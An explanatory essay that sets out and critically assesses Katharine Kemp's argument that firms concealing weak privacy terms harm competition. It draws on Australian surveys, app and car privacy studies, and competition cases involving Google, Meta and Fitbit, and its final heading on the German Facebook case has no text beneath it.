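# Katharine Kemp's argument that concealed data practices harm competition

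## What are concealed data practices, and what dispute did Kemp enter?

A firm engages in concealed data practices when it gives customers weak privacy protection and hides from them how weak that protection is, what it does with their data, and the possible consequences. Katharine Kemp, a law scholar at UNSW Sydney who works on competition, consumer protection and data privacy, proposed the term in 2019. She argues that these practices harm competition as well as consumers, and that competition authorities should therefore take privacy into account.

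The argument took about twenty months to reach its final form. In December 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces both competition law and consumer law, published a preliminary report on digital platforms such as Google and Facebook. Kemp and Rob Nicholls, who then taught in UNSW's business school, replied on 1 March 2019 in *Submission on the Digital Platforms Inquiry* (Kemp and Nicholls, 2019). Later that year Kemp reworded the definition in a UNSW working paper, *Concealed Data Practices and Competition Law* (Kemp, 2019), which closed with four requests to competition authorities. The European Competition Journal published the journal version, *Concealed data practices and competition law* (Kemp, 2020), on 5 November 2020. It keeps the working paper's definition and makes five requests.

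### Notice and choice

Much of privacy law rests on a model that American lawyers call notice and choice. A firm publishes its privacy terms, and the law treats the consumer as free to accept or refuse them. In its pure form, the model lets a firm collect and use data in any way the consumer agrees to. Its defenders argue that people differ widely in how much privacy they want, and that the state should not decide for them. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove calls the approach "privacy self-management".

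Australia largely follows this approach. Kemp explained in the working paper that the Privacy Act 1988 requires the organisations it covers to publish a policy stating what kinds of personal information they collect, how and why they use it, how people can access it, and whether it is likely to go overseas. The duty covers only information about an identified or reasonably identifiable person, and in 2019 the Act exempted many small businesses, which make up most Australian businesses. Consent plays a smaller role in European law. It is one of six legal grounds for processing data under the General Data Protection Regulation, and firms have other duties regardless of what their users have agreed to, though in practice firms often rely on consent there too.

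Kemp doubts the model partly because it came to prominence in the 1970s, when records were kept in filing cabinets and people could more or less know who held what. Phones, payment cards, wearable devices and household appliances now gather data all day, mostly out of sight. Firms have a reason to keep this collection hidden, since customers who understood it might object. Kemp gives the example of a fitness tracker, which would appeal less to a wearer who knew that its readings could one day raise the price of health insurance.

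### What competition law looks for

Market power is a firm's ability to raise its price or lower its quality without losing so many customers that it becomes unprofitable to do so. Competition law does not generally forbid a firm from having market power. The usual reasons, which Kemp and Nicholls give, are that the firm may have earned its position by being more efficient and that rivals may overtake a monopolist that performs badly.

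A dominant firm engages in exploitative conduct when it uses its position to impose worse terms on its customers. It engages in exclusionary conduct when it keeps rivals out, or holds them back, by means other than a better offer. European Union law can apply to both kinds. American monopolisation law requires exclusionary conduct, and Kemp thinks Australia's law on misuse of market power arguably does too. Many prohibitions also require the authority to show a substantial lessening of competition, which is the test for mergers in Australia.

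The distinction has practical consequences for privacy. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, held that Facebook had abused its dominance by collecting its users' data from other websites and combining it. The finding did not depend on whether anyone had been misled. A dominant firm that did the same in Australia or the United States, without obstructing its rivals, might well not break competition law.

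### Three views of privacy in competition law

Kemp sorts the earlier literature into two camps and then proposes a view of her own.

One camp treats privacy as a matter of taste. Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry argued in 2015 that people who keep using a service have accepted its privacy terms, and that weaker terms harm only a small group of privacy-sensitive users who have not protected themselves with the tools available. Daniel Sokol and Roisin Comerford argued in 2016 that antitrust, as Americans call competition law, protects consumer welfare measured by price and output, and that privacy does not fit those measures well. Maureen Ohlhausen and Alexander Okuliar, writing in 2015, thought it unnecessary and backward to extend antitrust to subjective harms unconnected with competition. All of them would leave privacy to consumer law and data protection law, if it needs law at all. Some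 writers add the "privacy paradox", which is that people say in surveys that they worry about privacy but keep using intrusive services, so perhaps they do not value it much.

This view combines two claims that Kemp disputes: that privacy is subjective, and that it falls outside the goals of competition law. A critic could give up the first claim and keep the second, because a real harm may still be another regulator's responsibility.

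The other camp treats data as a payment. On this view, the price of a free service is the value of the information the user hands over, and users are underpaid because they do not know that value and cannot bargain over it. Chris Hoofnagle and Jan Whittington have made arguments of this kind, as have Gianclaudio Malgieri and Bart Custers. If users knew the value, the competitive price might be negative, with the firm paying them. Proposed remedies include telling people what their data is worth and compensating them for it. Kemp compares the situation to charging a customer's bank account an undeclared and unknown amount each time they use the service. She doubts that anyone can work out the charge, because one person's record may be worth very little to a firm that profits from analysing millions of them, and because people value their own privacy very differently.

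Kemp instead regards data collection as an objective cost that the firm imposes on the consumer. It is like a service that makes its users install software that leaves their computers open to hackers. Most users never notice the weakness, and those who suffer from it never learn the cause, but it still makes the service worse. The cost doesn't depend on whether a given user minds. It also doesn't depend on what the firm gains, and here Kemp disagrees with the payment view, because a firm could earn almost nothing from a record and still expose the person it describes to fraud. Privacy is then part of a service's quality, which competition authorities already examine. In economic terms, a free service whose privacy worsens has raised its quality-adjusted price.

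Some writers reject the idea of bargaining over privacy altogether. The philosopher Anita Allen, for example, regards privacy as partly inalienable, and thinks people should not be able to trade away certain parts of it, just as they should not be able to sell an organ. Kemp calls this debate vital but leaves it aside. She argues that the bargains are happening and that they fail even by the standards of a free market.

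### The definition, in two versions

The March 2019 submission describes concealed data practices as a combination of overbroad use of data with a lack of transparency and choice. A platform engages in them when it:

1. collects a broad range of personal data, such as location and activity on other companies' websites, and uses it for a wide range of purposes, such as building commercial profiles;
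2. goes well beyond what is strictly necessary to provide the service;
3. adopts a privacy policy too long, broad or confusing for an average person to read, understand and compare with others;
4. opens that policy with comforting statements and leaves the worrying terms to the fine print;
5. describes the matters that most concern people vaguely, without naming precise uses or recipients;
6. offers no clear and separate choices about collection beyond what the service needs.

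The version Kemp published in 2020 is shorter and more abstract. It describes a supplier that offers terms with weak privacy protection and conceals from consumers the extent of those terms, the data practices that result, and the consequences of those practices. She adds that such terms "frequently" allow the supplier to collect, keep, use or disclose information beyond what the service requires and beyond what the consumer would reasonably expect.

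The rewording also changed the substance. The later definition can apply to any supplier, whereas the list referred to platforms. The list required practices to exceed what the service needs, which Kemp now treats as common but not necessary. The definition also omits the missing choices, though Kemp still discusses them at length, and adds consequences. The list is easier to apply because a reader could check most of it against a privacy policy. The later definition fits more cases, but applying it takes judgment because it sets no threshold for "weak". Neither version requires a false statement or proof of an intention to deceive, although Kemp remarks that the wording of many policies makes it hard to believe the concealment is accidental.

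The length of a privacy policy does not determine whether a firm's data practices are concealed. A firm could need many pages to describe modest uses that any customer would expect, without offering weak protection. Another could write two plain paragraphs that leave its customers unaware of who ends up with their data and what those recipients may infer from it. Kemp lists permissions that people often do not know they have given: to merge online and offline records into a profile, to track location inside buildings, to keep data indefinitely, to exchange it with data brokers, and to sell it as a separate asset. Even a reader who found all these clauses would have trouble working out what they might lead to in ten years.

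The test of what a service "needs" can be challenged because advertising pays for many free services, and advertisers pay for data. Sokol and Comerford, among others, have therefore suggested that broad collection may be a necessary part of the business. Kemp answers in a footnote that firms do not seem to limit their terms to what the funding requires, and instead give themselves an open-ended licence. That is a plausible reading of the terms, but she does not measure how much data the advertising would require.

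### How firms hide what they do

In 2020 Kemp drew her account of the techniques largely from regulators and consumer bodies, including the ACCC and the Norwegian Consumer Council. Her own later studies provide more direct evidence.

Many privacy policies begin with reassurance ("We care about your privacy") and list the uncontroversial uses first. In *Your Body Our Data*, Kemp (2023) examined twelve of the most popular fertility apps in Australia, chosen by downloads and active use. She read each app's privacy policy, the privacy messages on the developer's website, and the app's screens. Five of the twelve developers claimed not to sell data, but four of those five reserved the right, further down the policy, to sell it as a business asset, either alone or with the business. The developer of My Calendar wrote that it "will never sell your data", while its policy provided for the transfer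 of personal information in a sale of "any portion" of its assets. The records cover sex, miscarriage and medication. Kemp argues that the exception belongs next to the promise, even if a developer might not consider handing records to a buyer of the company to be selling data.

Firms also conceal data practices with vague and permissive wording. When a firm says that it "may" share information with "someone with whom we share some common commercial interest", the reader cannot tell whether this happens every day or never, but the firm has permission either way. Technical terms have a similar effect. For *Singled Out*, Kemp, Gupta and Campbell (2024) surveyed Australians about their understanding of data broking. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, which published the study with UNSW, reported that 81 percent appeared to have no understanding of "pseudonymised information", 74 percent none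 of "hashed email address" and 67 percent none of "advertising ID". These terms matter because of data matching. Hashing, for example, turns an email address into a code, and the same procedure always produces the same code for the same address, so two companies can recognise a shared customer without exchanging the address. Kemp noted in The Conversation that such terms have no legal definition in Australia and no fixed meaning in practice.

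Defaults and choice screens also help conceal data practices. The intrusive setting is often the default, and users must take needless steps to change it. Kemp cites policies under which a firm infers a person's location from other data after the person has refused location tracking. The fertility study describes a choice screen in the app Pregnancy+. In January 2023, it offered new users "Gold" or "Silver" membership in identical words, except that Gold had three stars and Silver one. A link that was supposed to explain the difference opened the entire privacy notice, about 5,500 words long, with a button at the bottom that selected Gold. More than 1,100 words into the notice, Kemp found that with Gold the app would also use the member's advertising ID, which allowed the developer, Philips, to target the member on Facebook, Google and Pinterest. By late March, the screen warned that Silver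 members might see irrelevant advertisements.

Firms also commonly reserve the right to change their terms without asking customers, and tell them to check the website for amendments. Nobody can do this for dozens of suppliers. The right may also pass to whoever buys the business, and the buyer may have very different plans for the data.

Studies of this kind show what firms allow themselves to do with data and how they present it, but not what happens to the data afterwards. Kemp herself says that knowledge of this generally comes from sporadic press reports after major breaches. The evidence is therefore stronger for weak terms and poor disclosure than for the practices and consequences that her definition also covers.

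### What consumers understand

Kemp's best-known figure, from the ACCC's preliminary report of December 2018, is that 36 percent of Australian consumers believed a company with a privacy policy would not share their information with anyone. A footnote in her article cites a lower figure from an online survey of 1,000 adults, which Roy Morgan conducted for the Consumer Policy Research Centre in February and March 2018. Almost one in five held the same belief, and another 22 percent said they did not know enough to answer. The mistake is clearly common, but one estimate is nearly twice the other.

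Kemp cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that an average person would need 244 hours a year, or six working weeks, to read every privacy policy put before them. CHOICE's *Worried your address, birth date or health data is being sold?* mentions a more recent study, cited by the ACCC, that put the figure at over 46 hours a month, or more than 550 a year. The two estimates may not be comparable, and hardly anyone attempts the task they describe.

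Even a single purchase can require a lot of reading. *Driving Blind* (Kemp, 2024) was the first in-depth analysis of privacy terms for internet-connected cars in Australia, and it covered 15 of the most popular new-car brands (Insurance Journal, 2024). A buyer had to find around three documents per brand, just under 14,000 words in all. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, estimated that reading them would take 45 minutes to an hour.

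The most recent national figures come from the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026), which surveyed 1,504 adults from a probability-based panel between 16 and 30 March 2026. Of these, 69 percent said they always or often agree to privacy policies without reading most or all of them, 61 percent said they do not understand what organisations do with their information, and 68 percent said that consent rarely or never feels like a genuine choice. The share who think most organisations they deal with are transparent fell from 42 percent in 2023 to 24 percent. These answers are self-reports, so they do not show whether the specific false belief found in the 2018 surveys has become less common.

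In the survey, people who usually accept privacy policies unread were just as likely as everyone else, at 87 percent, to say that they worry more about privacy than they did five years ago. They were also more likely than people who read policies at least sometimes to feel that consent is rarely or never a real choice, by 73 percent to 56. The OAIC suggests that they may skip the policies more out of resignation than indifference. A survey taken at one moment cannot prove that, but its results make unread policies poor evidence that people do not care about privacy.

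## How does hiding data practices harm consumers and weaken competition?

Kemp's 2020 article begins with harm to individual consumers and ends with harm to competition. She does not number her steps, but the argument has six premises:

1. Weak privacy terms impose costs on consumers, whether or not a particular consumer notices or minds.
2. These costs lower the quality of the service. If nothing else about the service improves, its quality-adjusted price rises.
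3. When a firm conceals its data practices, consumers cannot tell how large the costs are or compare them with those of a rival.
4. People will not pay more, or give up features, to avoid a cost they cannot assess. A rival therefore gains little by protecting privacy better.
5. The firm that conceals its practices earns advertising revenue from the data and can spend it on features that attract more users, who supply more data.
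6. Firms can also use the data in other markets, against the people it describes.

Kemp concludes that concealed data practices can create or extend market power by means other than superior efficiency, and that they weaken competition both where firms collect the data and where they later use it. She documents the harms to consumers in detail, but relies more on economic reasoning and official reports for her claims about rivals and market power.

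### Three kinds of harm

Firms create more chances for theft and misuse when they collect more data, keep it longer and share it more widely. Kemp argues that good security does not remove this danger, because even well-defended systems are likely to be breached eventually and a firm's own staff may misuse its records. Identity thieves sometimes wait for a second breach to supply details missing from the first. Victims can spend years clearing their names of the thieves' debts and crimes, and people cannot replace leaked fingerprints.

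Kemp counts the added exposure as a harm even if no theft follows. She compares it to medical malpractice that makes a patient more vulnerable to a disease, which the law can treat as damage before the patient falls ill. The comparison is sound, since most people would pay something to avoid a serious risk, but it doesn't show how much risk any one firm adds. One more copy of a person's date of birth may add little risk if dozens of companies already hold it, but a firm that holds the only copy of a medical history adds a lot.

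A second harm is that firms learn things people did not mean to tell them. Shoppers know that they have given a website their name and card number, but probably not that it records how fast they scroll and where the mouse hovers. Kemp also cites a product from the data broker Acxiom that let a shop obtain a customer's address by asking only for a postcode and combining it with details of the sale. Combining datasets can also identify people in records that firms had made anonymous. Her example is from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when South Korean authorities published supposedly anonymous movements of infected people, and internet users identified and hounded some of them. The case shows how easily people can be re-identified, but it is not evidence about concealment by firms, because a government published the records openly.

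This harm also fits Kemp's claim that the detriment is objective less well than identity theft does. She describes it as the disclosure of information that the consumer "does not wish to disclose", so it depends partly on the consumer's wishes. She could reply that the consumer never had the chance to decide, which is a loss whatever they would have decided.

Finally, firms can use profiles to discriminate against people, manipulate them or exclude them from offers. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that data brokers traded lists with names such as "Diabetes Interest", "Financially Challenged" and "Urban Scramble". The Australian data broker Quantium said it divided the country's households into 15 segments, including "Affluent Adventurers" and "Suburban Thrift". Kemp argues that a firm with such information can charge some people more for insurance or credit, give them worse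 service because it expects little profit from them, or approach them when they are most vulnerable. The list names show that firms sort people, but not how often this costs them money. A retailer might, for example, use "Suburban Thrift" to decide who receives a discount.

### Why Kemp calls it a cost and not a payment

Kemp uses the analogy of required software that leaves computers open to hackers to explain how she thinks competition assessments should account for these harms. Compensation would be the natural remedy if the users were "paying with data", but it would leave their computers just as easy to hack.

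Under this analogy, a free service can also leave consumers worse off than if they had not used it. Kemp mentions Brightest Flashlight Free, an app that turned a phone into a torch and, without telling users, sent their precise location and a persistent device identifier to advertising networks and others. The torch may not have been useful enough to justify sharing that data.

Most services are harder to judge because the data also helps fund or improve them. Kemp and Nicholls accepted in 2019 that data collection is not generally harmful on balance, and asked regulators to weigh its harms as well as its benefits.

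### From lower quality to weaker competition

An authority that looked only at money would miss a rise in the quality-adjusted price of a free service, because the monetary price stays at zero. Kemp adds that one indicator of market power is a firm's ability to weaken privacy without offsetting benefits and still keep its customers. Concealment makes that indicator harder to interpret. Customers may stay because they have no better alternative, which suggests market power, or because they haven't noticed the change, which could happen even at a very small firm.

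Kemp's argument about dominance concerns multisided platforms, which bring together distinct groups such as social media users and advertisers. She describes a loop in which a platform gathers detailed data about its users, and advertisers pay more because they can target narrow groups. The platform spends the revenue on features and uses its knowledge of people's interests and biases to keep them on the service. More people join, which gives the platform more data to attract advertisers.

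A platform that was entirely open about its data practices could benefit from the same loop, but users who understood how much it collected might leave as the collection grew. Concealment removes this constraint, because users who do not understand how much is collected have no reason to leave over it.

Part of the loop benefits people, since users get more features and advertisers get better targeting. Kemp and Nicholls themselves raise the objection that the platform may keep its position by offering both groups a better product. They answer that these benefits must be weighed against the harm to users. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can say whether a platform holds its position "by means other than superior efficiency" until someone has weighed them.

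A rival that protects privacy earns less from advertising, so it has to offer fewer features or charge a fee. It also has trouble showing customers what they would get in return, because they cannot see what the incumbent does with their data. Kemp points out that customers also cannot use price to judge quality when services are free. The rival could advertise its better privacy, but customers have little reason to believe the claim, because they have read "We care about your privacy" on the websites of many companies that did not mean it.

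If protecting privacy wins few customers and weakening it brings in money, every firm has a reason to weaken it. Kemp calls this a possible "race to the bottom". It resembles what economists call a market for lemons, "lemon" being American slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling them. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) cites several earlier works that apply this idea to websites and apps. It also cites Joseph Turow, who interviewed people in online marketing and concluded that competition pushes firms towards more invasive practices.

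Kemp and Nicholls said in 2019 that concealed data practices harm competition "even in markets where no player has substantial market power", because customers cannot choose between services based on privacy. This claim is easier to defend than the one about dominance, since it requires only that customers cannot compare services. It is also harder to base a competition case on, because many of competition law's prohibitions apply only to firms with market power.

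The last part of Kemp's argument concerns firms that collect data in one market and may use it, or pass it on, in another where the same person is shopping for something else. Kemp argues that a seller who knows a shopper's habits and weaknesses can focus on getting the most out of that shopper and making comparison difficult, instead of making the best offer. She cites a 2012 Wall Street Journal report that the travel website Orbitz steered Mac users to pricier hotels. She also quotes a video about Woolworths Rewards, an Australian supermarket loyalty scheme, which described software that examines what members have bought, how often and at what price, to answer questions such as "Do they even care about price?" The scheme used the answers to choose offers for each member. Members who care about price might well gain from this, at the expense of those who do not. Kemp's stronger point is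 that neither group knows about it, so neither can respond by shopping elsewhere.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and is not Kemp's. Service A and its rival, B, are both free. A's features are worth 60 to each user, and its hidden privacy harm is 25. B's features are worth 45, and its privacy harm is 5.

| | Features | Privacy cost | Value to an uninformed user | Value to an informed user |
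|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 60 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Service B | 45 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Service A with a smaller hidden cost | 60 | 15 | 60 | 45 |

Uninformed users choose A, by 60 to 45. Informed users choose B, by 40 to 35. Concealment therefore lets the worse service win the market and leaves each user 5 worse off than with B. But if A's hidden harm is only 15, informed users also choose A, by 45 to 40. Concealment changes which service wins only if A's hidden harm is more than 20. Kemp does not estimate these amounts, so she shows that concealment can protect an inferior service, but not how often it does.

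Concealment can do harm even when A would win without it. A has to keep its privacy cost below 20 to avoid losing informed users to B, but it can raise that cost to 25, or to 70, without losing any uninformed users. This harm would not show up in market shares, which would stay the same.

### How much does concealment add to dominance?

Kemp acknowledges that digital markets are hard to enter for reasons unrelated to concealment. A social network is worth more to each user when more people are on it, large platforms earn more per user, and a firm with several services can combine the data from all of them. Beyond a certain point, such a market may "tip" to a single firm. These forces might keep a platform dominant even if every user understood what it did with their data.

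Suppose, in the invented example, that A's hidden harm is 15 and that its features are worth 15 more than B's only because it has more users. An informed user who moved to B alone would get 40 instead of 45, so they would stay with A. If everyone moved together, B's features would be worth 60 and each user would get 55. Better information does not solve this problem, because users lack a way to move at the same time.

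Research on web search gives some idea of how far consumers' ignorance can explain their choices. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied the competition between Google and Bing on desktop computers in the United States. They recruited 2,354 people, recorded their searches through a browser extension and randomly assigned them to different treatments. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2 percent chose Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept using it after the payment ended. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

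The researchers estimated from these results that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality. This supports Kemp's argument to the extent that a dominant firm can benefit from what people do not know about its rivals. It also suggests that this benefit is limited, since Google would keep about three quarters of the market.

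Two further results are less favourable to Kemp's argument. Allcott and colleagues made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its search results. These participants rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change, although the data are compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. If people accept a decline in quality that they can see, they may also accept a loss of privacy once they learn of it. The researchers also estimated, more speculatively, that giving Bing all of Google's data on searches and clicks would have little effect on market shares. That casts doubt on the idea that data entrenches a platform by directly improving its service.

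However, none of the treatments gave participants information about privacy, and Bing does not market itself on privacy. The researchers also did not model the advertising side of the market, where most of the loop Kemp describes takes place.

### Does clearer information change what people choose?

Apple provided a more direct test in December 2020, when it began requiring App Store apps to display a short, standardised privacy label. If concealment holds back competition on privacy, clear labels should move customers away from intrusive apps.

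Bian, Ma and Tang compared the iPhone version of each app with its Android version, which had no such label. They report in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* that after the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14 percent relative to the Android version, and revenue fell by 15 percent. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data and for apps with close substitutes, as Kemp's argument would predict. The sample included the top 10,000 apps in the United States and another 10,000 from nine other countries, according to *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*, Jin's (2023) slides discussing the study.

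Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found a much smaller effect. They followed the top 100 apps in each App Store category and used an app's rank as a measure of demand. Among the top free apps, a label disclosing data used for tracking was associated with a drop of about 0.5 percent in rank. They found no significant effect for paid apps.

The two findings may be compatible. Rank is relative, so if labels reduced downloads of every app by a similar amount, the ranks would hardly change. But a fall in average downloads doesn't show whether people moved to apps with better privacy or just downloaded fewer apps, and that difference matters a great deal for competition. In Garg and Telang's results, a label for data "not linked to you", the least intrusive kind, was associated with almost the same drop in rank (0.46 percent) as a label for tracking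 (0.49 percent), which suggests that users were not making fine comparisons. Developers also fill in the labels themselves, so a label may not describe what an app really does.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT in June 2026. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 percent did not know whether their own assistant's developer trained its models on them. After adjusting for concern, education and other differences, those who knew had taken an average of 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats, than those who did not.

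Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that privacy behaviour is a problem of information, not preference, but her figures support a weaker claim. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more protective measures, so two points of concern matter about as much as knowing the policy. People who already want to protect themselves may also be more likely to look up the policy. Most of the measures are settings within a service, so using them does not mean a customer has switched to a rival.

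Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical plans with openly stated prices and data practices. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. People do seem willing to pay for privacy when they can see what they are buying, so a rival could compete by offering better protection. These purchases were hypothetical, though, and only 18 percent of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

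## What does Kemp ask of competition authorities, and do the objections succeed?

Kemp accepts that the weakening of competition she describes "may not amount to a contravention of competition legislation in itself". She therefore does not ask authorities to prosecute firms simply for concealing their data practices. Her five requests mostly concern work that authorities already do. She asks them to:

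1. stop treating people's acceptance of privacy terms as evidence that they prefer those terms;
2. count privacy when they assess competition and market power;
3. treat a further loss of competition on privacy as more serious where firms already conceal their data practices;
4. use their investigations to explain those practices to the public;
5. support rights to move personal data between firms, as long as the rules put consumers in control.

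### Does accepting privacy terms show a preference?

The economist Justus Haucap, writing about the German Facebook case in 2019, argued that behaviour is a better guide to what people want than surveys. Many people share their data to get better services, so he found it "difficult to conceive how users can be exploited". He was using the privacy paradox to make a legal argument that if users have chosen the terms, a dominant firm has not imposed them.

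Economists usually assume that people's "revealed preferences", the preferences implied by their choices, match their true interests. Kemp draws on work by the economist John Beshears and colleagues, who examined when that assumption fails. She gives four reasons to doubt it for choices about data. People often make no active choice, because the firm sets the default or infers consent from their use of the service. The decision is also very complex. People learn little from experience, since they rarely find out what happened to their data. And firms market the choice they want people to make, for instance by writing reassuring privacy policies.

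These reasons are enough to stop an authority from inferring that users are indifferent to privacy, but they do not show that people would choose more privacy if they could. Better evidence comes from Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps ask permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. Bamberger and Corren (2026) report in *Untangling Privacy and Competition* that Meta, Facebook's owner, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in a year. The loss would probably have been smaller if most users had been happy to be tracked. However, users gave up almost nothing by refusing, so the episode does not show how much money or convenience they would give up for privacy. Haucap's argument fails as a general rule, but an authority still needs evidence of what informed users would choose.

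### Can an authority weigh privacy against other qualities?

Manne and Sperry, who regard privacy as a matter of taste, also raise a measurement problem. A search engine that keeps more data may produce better results but worse privacy. Some users gain and others lose, and an authority has no common scale for comparing the two effects.

Kemp replies that authorities do not usually quantify the benefits of free services either. They accept that a free map or social network is valuable without putting a price on it, so the lack of a price is no reason to ignore its harms. She asks them to consider whether the plausible harms are proportionate to the plausible benefits.

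Kemp also cites attempts to build better tools. To define a market, authorities commonly ask whether a monopolist could profitably make a small but lasting price increase. The law scholar Maurice Stucke has discussed a version that replaces the price increase with a small but lasting decrease in privacy protection. Samson Esayas has suggested measuring a platform's power by the time people spend on it. Neither proposal solves the problem, because there is no agreed unit for a "small" loss of privacy, and people may spend more time on a platform simply because it has improved.

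Kemp's reply refutes the case for leaving privacy out of competition analysis altogether. It helps less when the benefits and harms are both substantial, because a judge then needs a way to decide which is larger.

That difficulty arose in the US government's search monopoly case against Google. The Department of Justice argued that Google's conduct had reduced the quality of search, including its privacy, and that Google's ability to offer less privacy without losing users was evidence of monopoly power. In August 2024 the court held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, but it did not accept the privacy argument. It called using privacy to show monopoly power "questionable", and said the plaintiffs had offered no framework for deciding whether Google's privacy protection was worse than it should be. Users might be willing to give up some privacy for better search results.

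In her first request, Kemp warns against that last inference, which is sound only if users know what they are giving up. But the plaintiffs had the burden of proof, so the court only had to find that they had not ruled out an informed trade by users. The court's complaint about the missing framework also applies to Kemp's article, where she tells authorities to weigh privacy but does not explain how to judge when a firm offers too little of it.

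The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similar argument against Meta. It alleged that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in personal social networking. It treated privacy as part of a service's quality, and argued that Facebook's ability to weaken privacy without losing much user engagement was evidence of its power. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly once TikTok and YouTube were counted as competitors.

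An authority can also accept Kemp's second request and still measure privacy badly. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission called privacy an important parameter of competition. It thought LinkedIn's German rival Xing seemed to offer more privacy, partly because Xing's users ticked a box to accept the privacy policy, while LinkedIn's users accepted it by pressing "Join now". Bamberger and Corren object that neither click shows meaningful consent. Kemp would have to agree, since users who tick a box without reading the policy learn nothing about how the firm uses their data.

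### Mergers where little privacy competition remains

Kemp's third request is that authorities more readily find a substantial lessening of competition when conduct further reduces competition on privacy that concealment has already weakened. A dominant firm might buy a rival with better privacy, or remove privacy apps from its app store. A group of firms might agree on a code of conduct that stops any of them from offering more protection. Buying a messaging service that competes on privacy, for example, removes more of that competition if it is the only such service than if it is one of ten.

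Kemp's approach conflicts with a common one, under which authorities consider privacy in a merger only if the merging firms already compete on it. That test can reward concealment, because the better firms have hidden their practices, the less customers compare them and the less privacy competition an authority will find. Kemp's approach avoids this result, but it needs a limit. If concealment has removed all competition on privacy, a merger cannot reduce it further, so the authority must show that one of the firms would probably have competed on privacy in future.

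The European Commission faced a case of this kind in 2014, when Facebook bought WhatsApp. It found that messaging apps competed partly on privacy and security, which users increasingly valued. But it treated concerns about Facebook's growing stock of data as a matter for data protection law, and looked at competition in online advertising. It reasoned that advertisers would have enough alternatives even if Facebook used WhatsApp's data to sell advertisements. It approved the merger without restricting the use of data, after the companies indicated that they could not feasibly combine their user records.

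In 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms to allow users' phone numbers to be matched with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that this had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook had known it. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information, but did not reopen its approval of the merger. Under Kemp's third request, the Commission would have had to ask how many messaging services with strong privacy would remain after the merger. It might still have approved the merger, because it noted that other privacy-focused apps had entered the market.

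Regulators paid more attention to data when Google bought Fitbit, which makes wearable fitness trackers. In December 2020 the European Commission approved the purchase on condition that Google keep Fitbit's health and wellness data separate from its advertising data, not use it for advertising, and let users decide whether other Google services could have it. The ACCC was more sceptical. In June 2020 it had observed that Google's promise about advertising was not binding and that a buyer's stated intentions may change. In December it rejected undertakings Google had offered, and Google completed the purchase in January 2021 while the ACCC was still investigating.

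The European conditions protect Fitbit's users from one use of their data, whether or not those users read a privacy policy. But the conditions do not preserve Fitbit as an independent firm that might have competed with Google on privacy. Kemp's third request concerns the loss of such potential competitors.

### Explaining data practices to the public

Ohlhausen and Okuliar argued that antitrust law and its enforcers are poorly suited to privacy problems. Kemp answers that competition authorities have an advantage over consumers because they can demand internal documents and have specialists to read them. She cites Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that compulsory disclosure often fails and that people may need experts to interpret complicated information for them.

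The German competition authority did this in its case against Facebook when it told the public that a website with a "Like" button could start sending data to Facebook as soon as someone opened the page, even if they never clicked the button. The American search judgment also contains a comparison that few users could have made for themselves. Google kept user data for 18 months, logged IP addresses, which help identify a user's device or connection, and tracked search sessions. Its rival DuckDuckGo did not log those addresses or track sessions. The court gave the comparison little weight as evidence of monopoly power, but anyone choosing a search engine could use it.

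The objection about measurement does not defeat this request, since an authority can describe what a firm does without deciding how much it harms each user. The request is also consistent with Kemp's concession, because an authority can publish a market study without finding that anyone broke the law. The main drawback is that the process can be slow. The search case began in 2020 and the court made its findings in 2024, and a firm can rewrite its privacy policy several times in that period.

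### Moving data between firms

Data portability is a person's right to have one firm transfer their data to another. Kemp supports it because it makes switching easier and weakens the hold of dominant firms. It would also let people punish a firm whose practices they come to dislike, if combined with a right to have that firm erase its copy.

Her Australian example is the Consumer Data Right, under which a customer can direct a bank to send their data to another accredited firm. In 2020 the government planned to extend the scheme across the economy, one sector at a time. It added energy in November 2022, but in 2023 it paused plans for telecommunications, insurance and superannuation. The scheme has so far expanded more slowly than under the plan Kemp described, and it did not begin with the social media and search companies that feature most in her argument.

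Australian banks wanted "reciprocity". They complained that technology platforms could use the scheme to obtain banking data without giving the banks data in return, such as data on customers' shopping or social media use. Kemp objects that this would turn a right for consumers into a system for firms to trade data about them. Firms would learn more about their customers without becoming any more transparent to them. To keep the customer from becoming "a more trusting pawn", she wants strong consumer controls, transparency and regulatory oversight.

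Even a well-designed portability scheme leaves copies of the data in more places, each of which can be breached. Bamberger and Corren add that people may also move information about their friends, who have not agreed to the transfer. They cite the economist Jan Krämer, whose models suggest that portability can give both new and established firms reasons to collect more data. Portability may also fail to help small rivals, because customers can use it to take their data to the largest platform. Kemp cites a proposal by Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla to require only the dominant firm to offer portability, which would reduce this last problem. The proposal would not address the extra copies, and erasure rights help only if firms comply with them.

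### The German Facebook case

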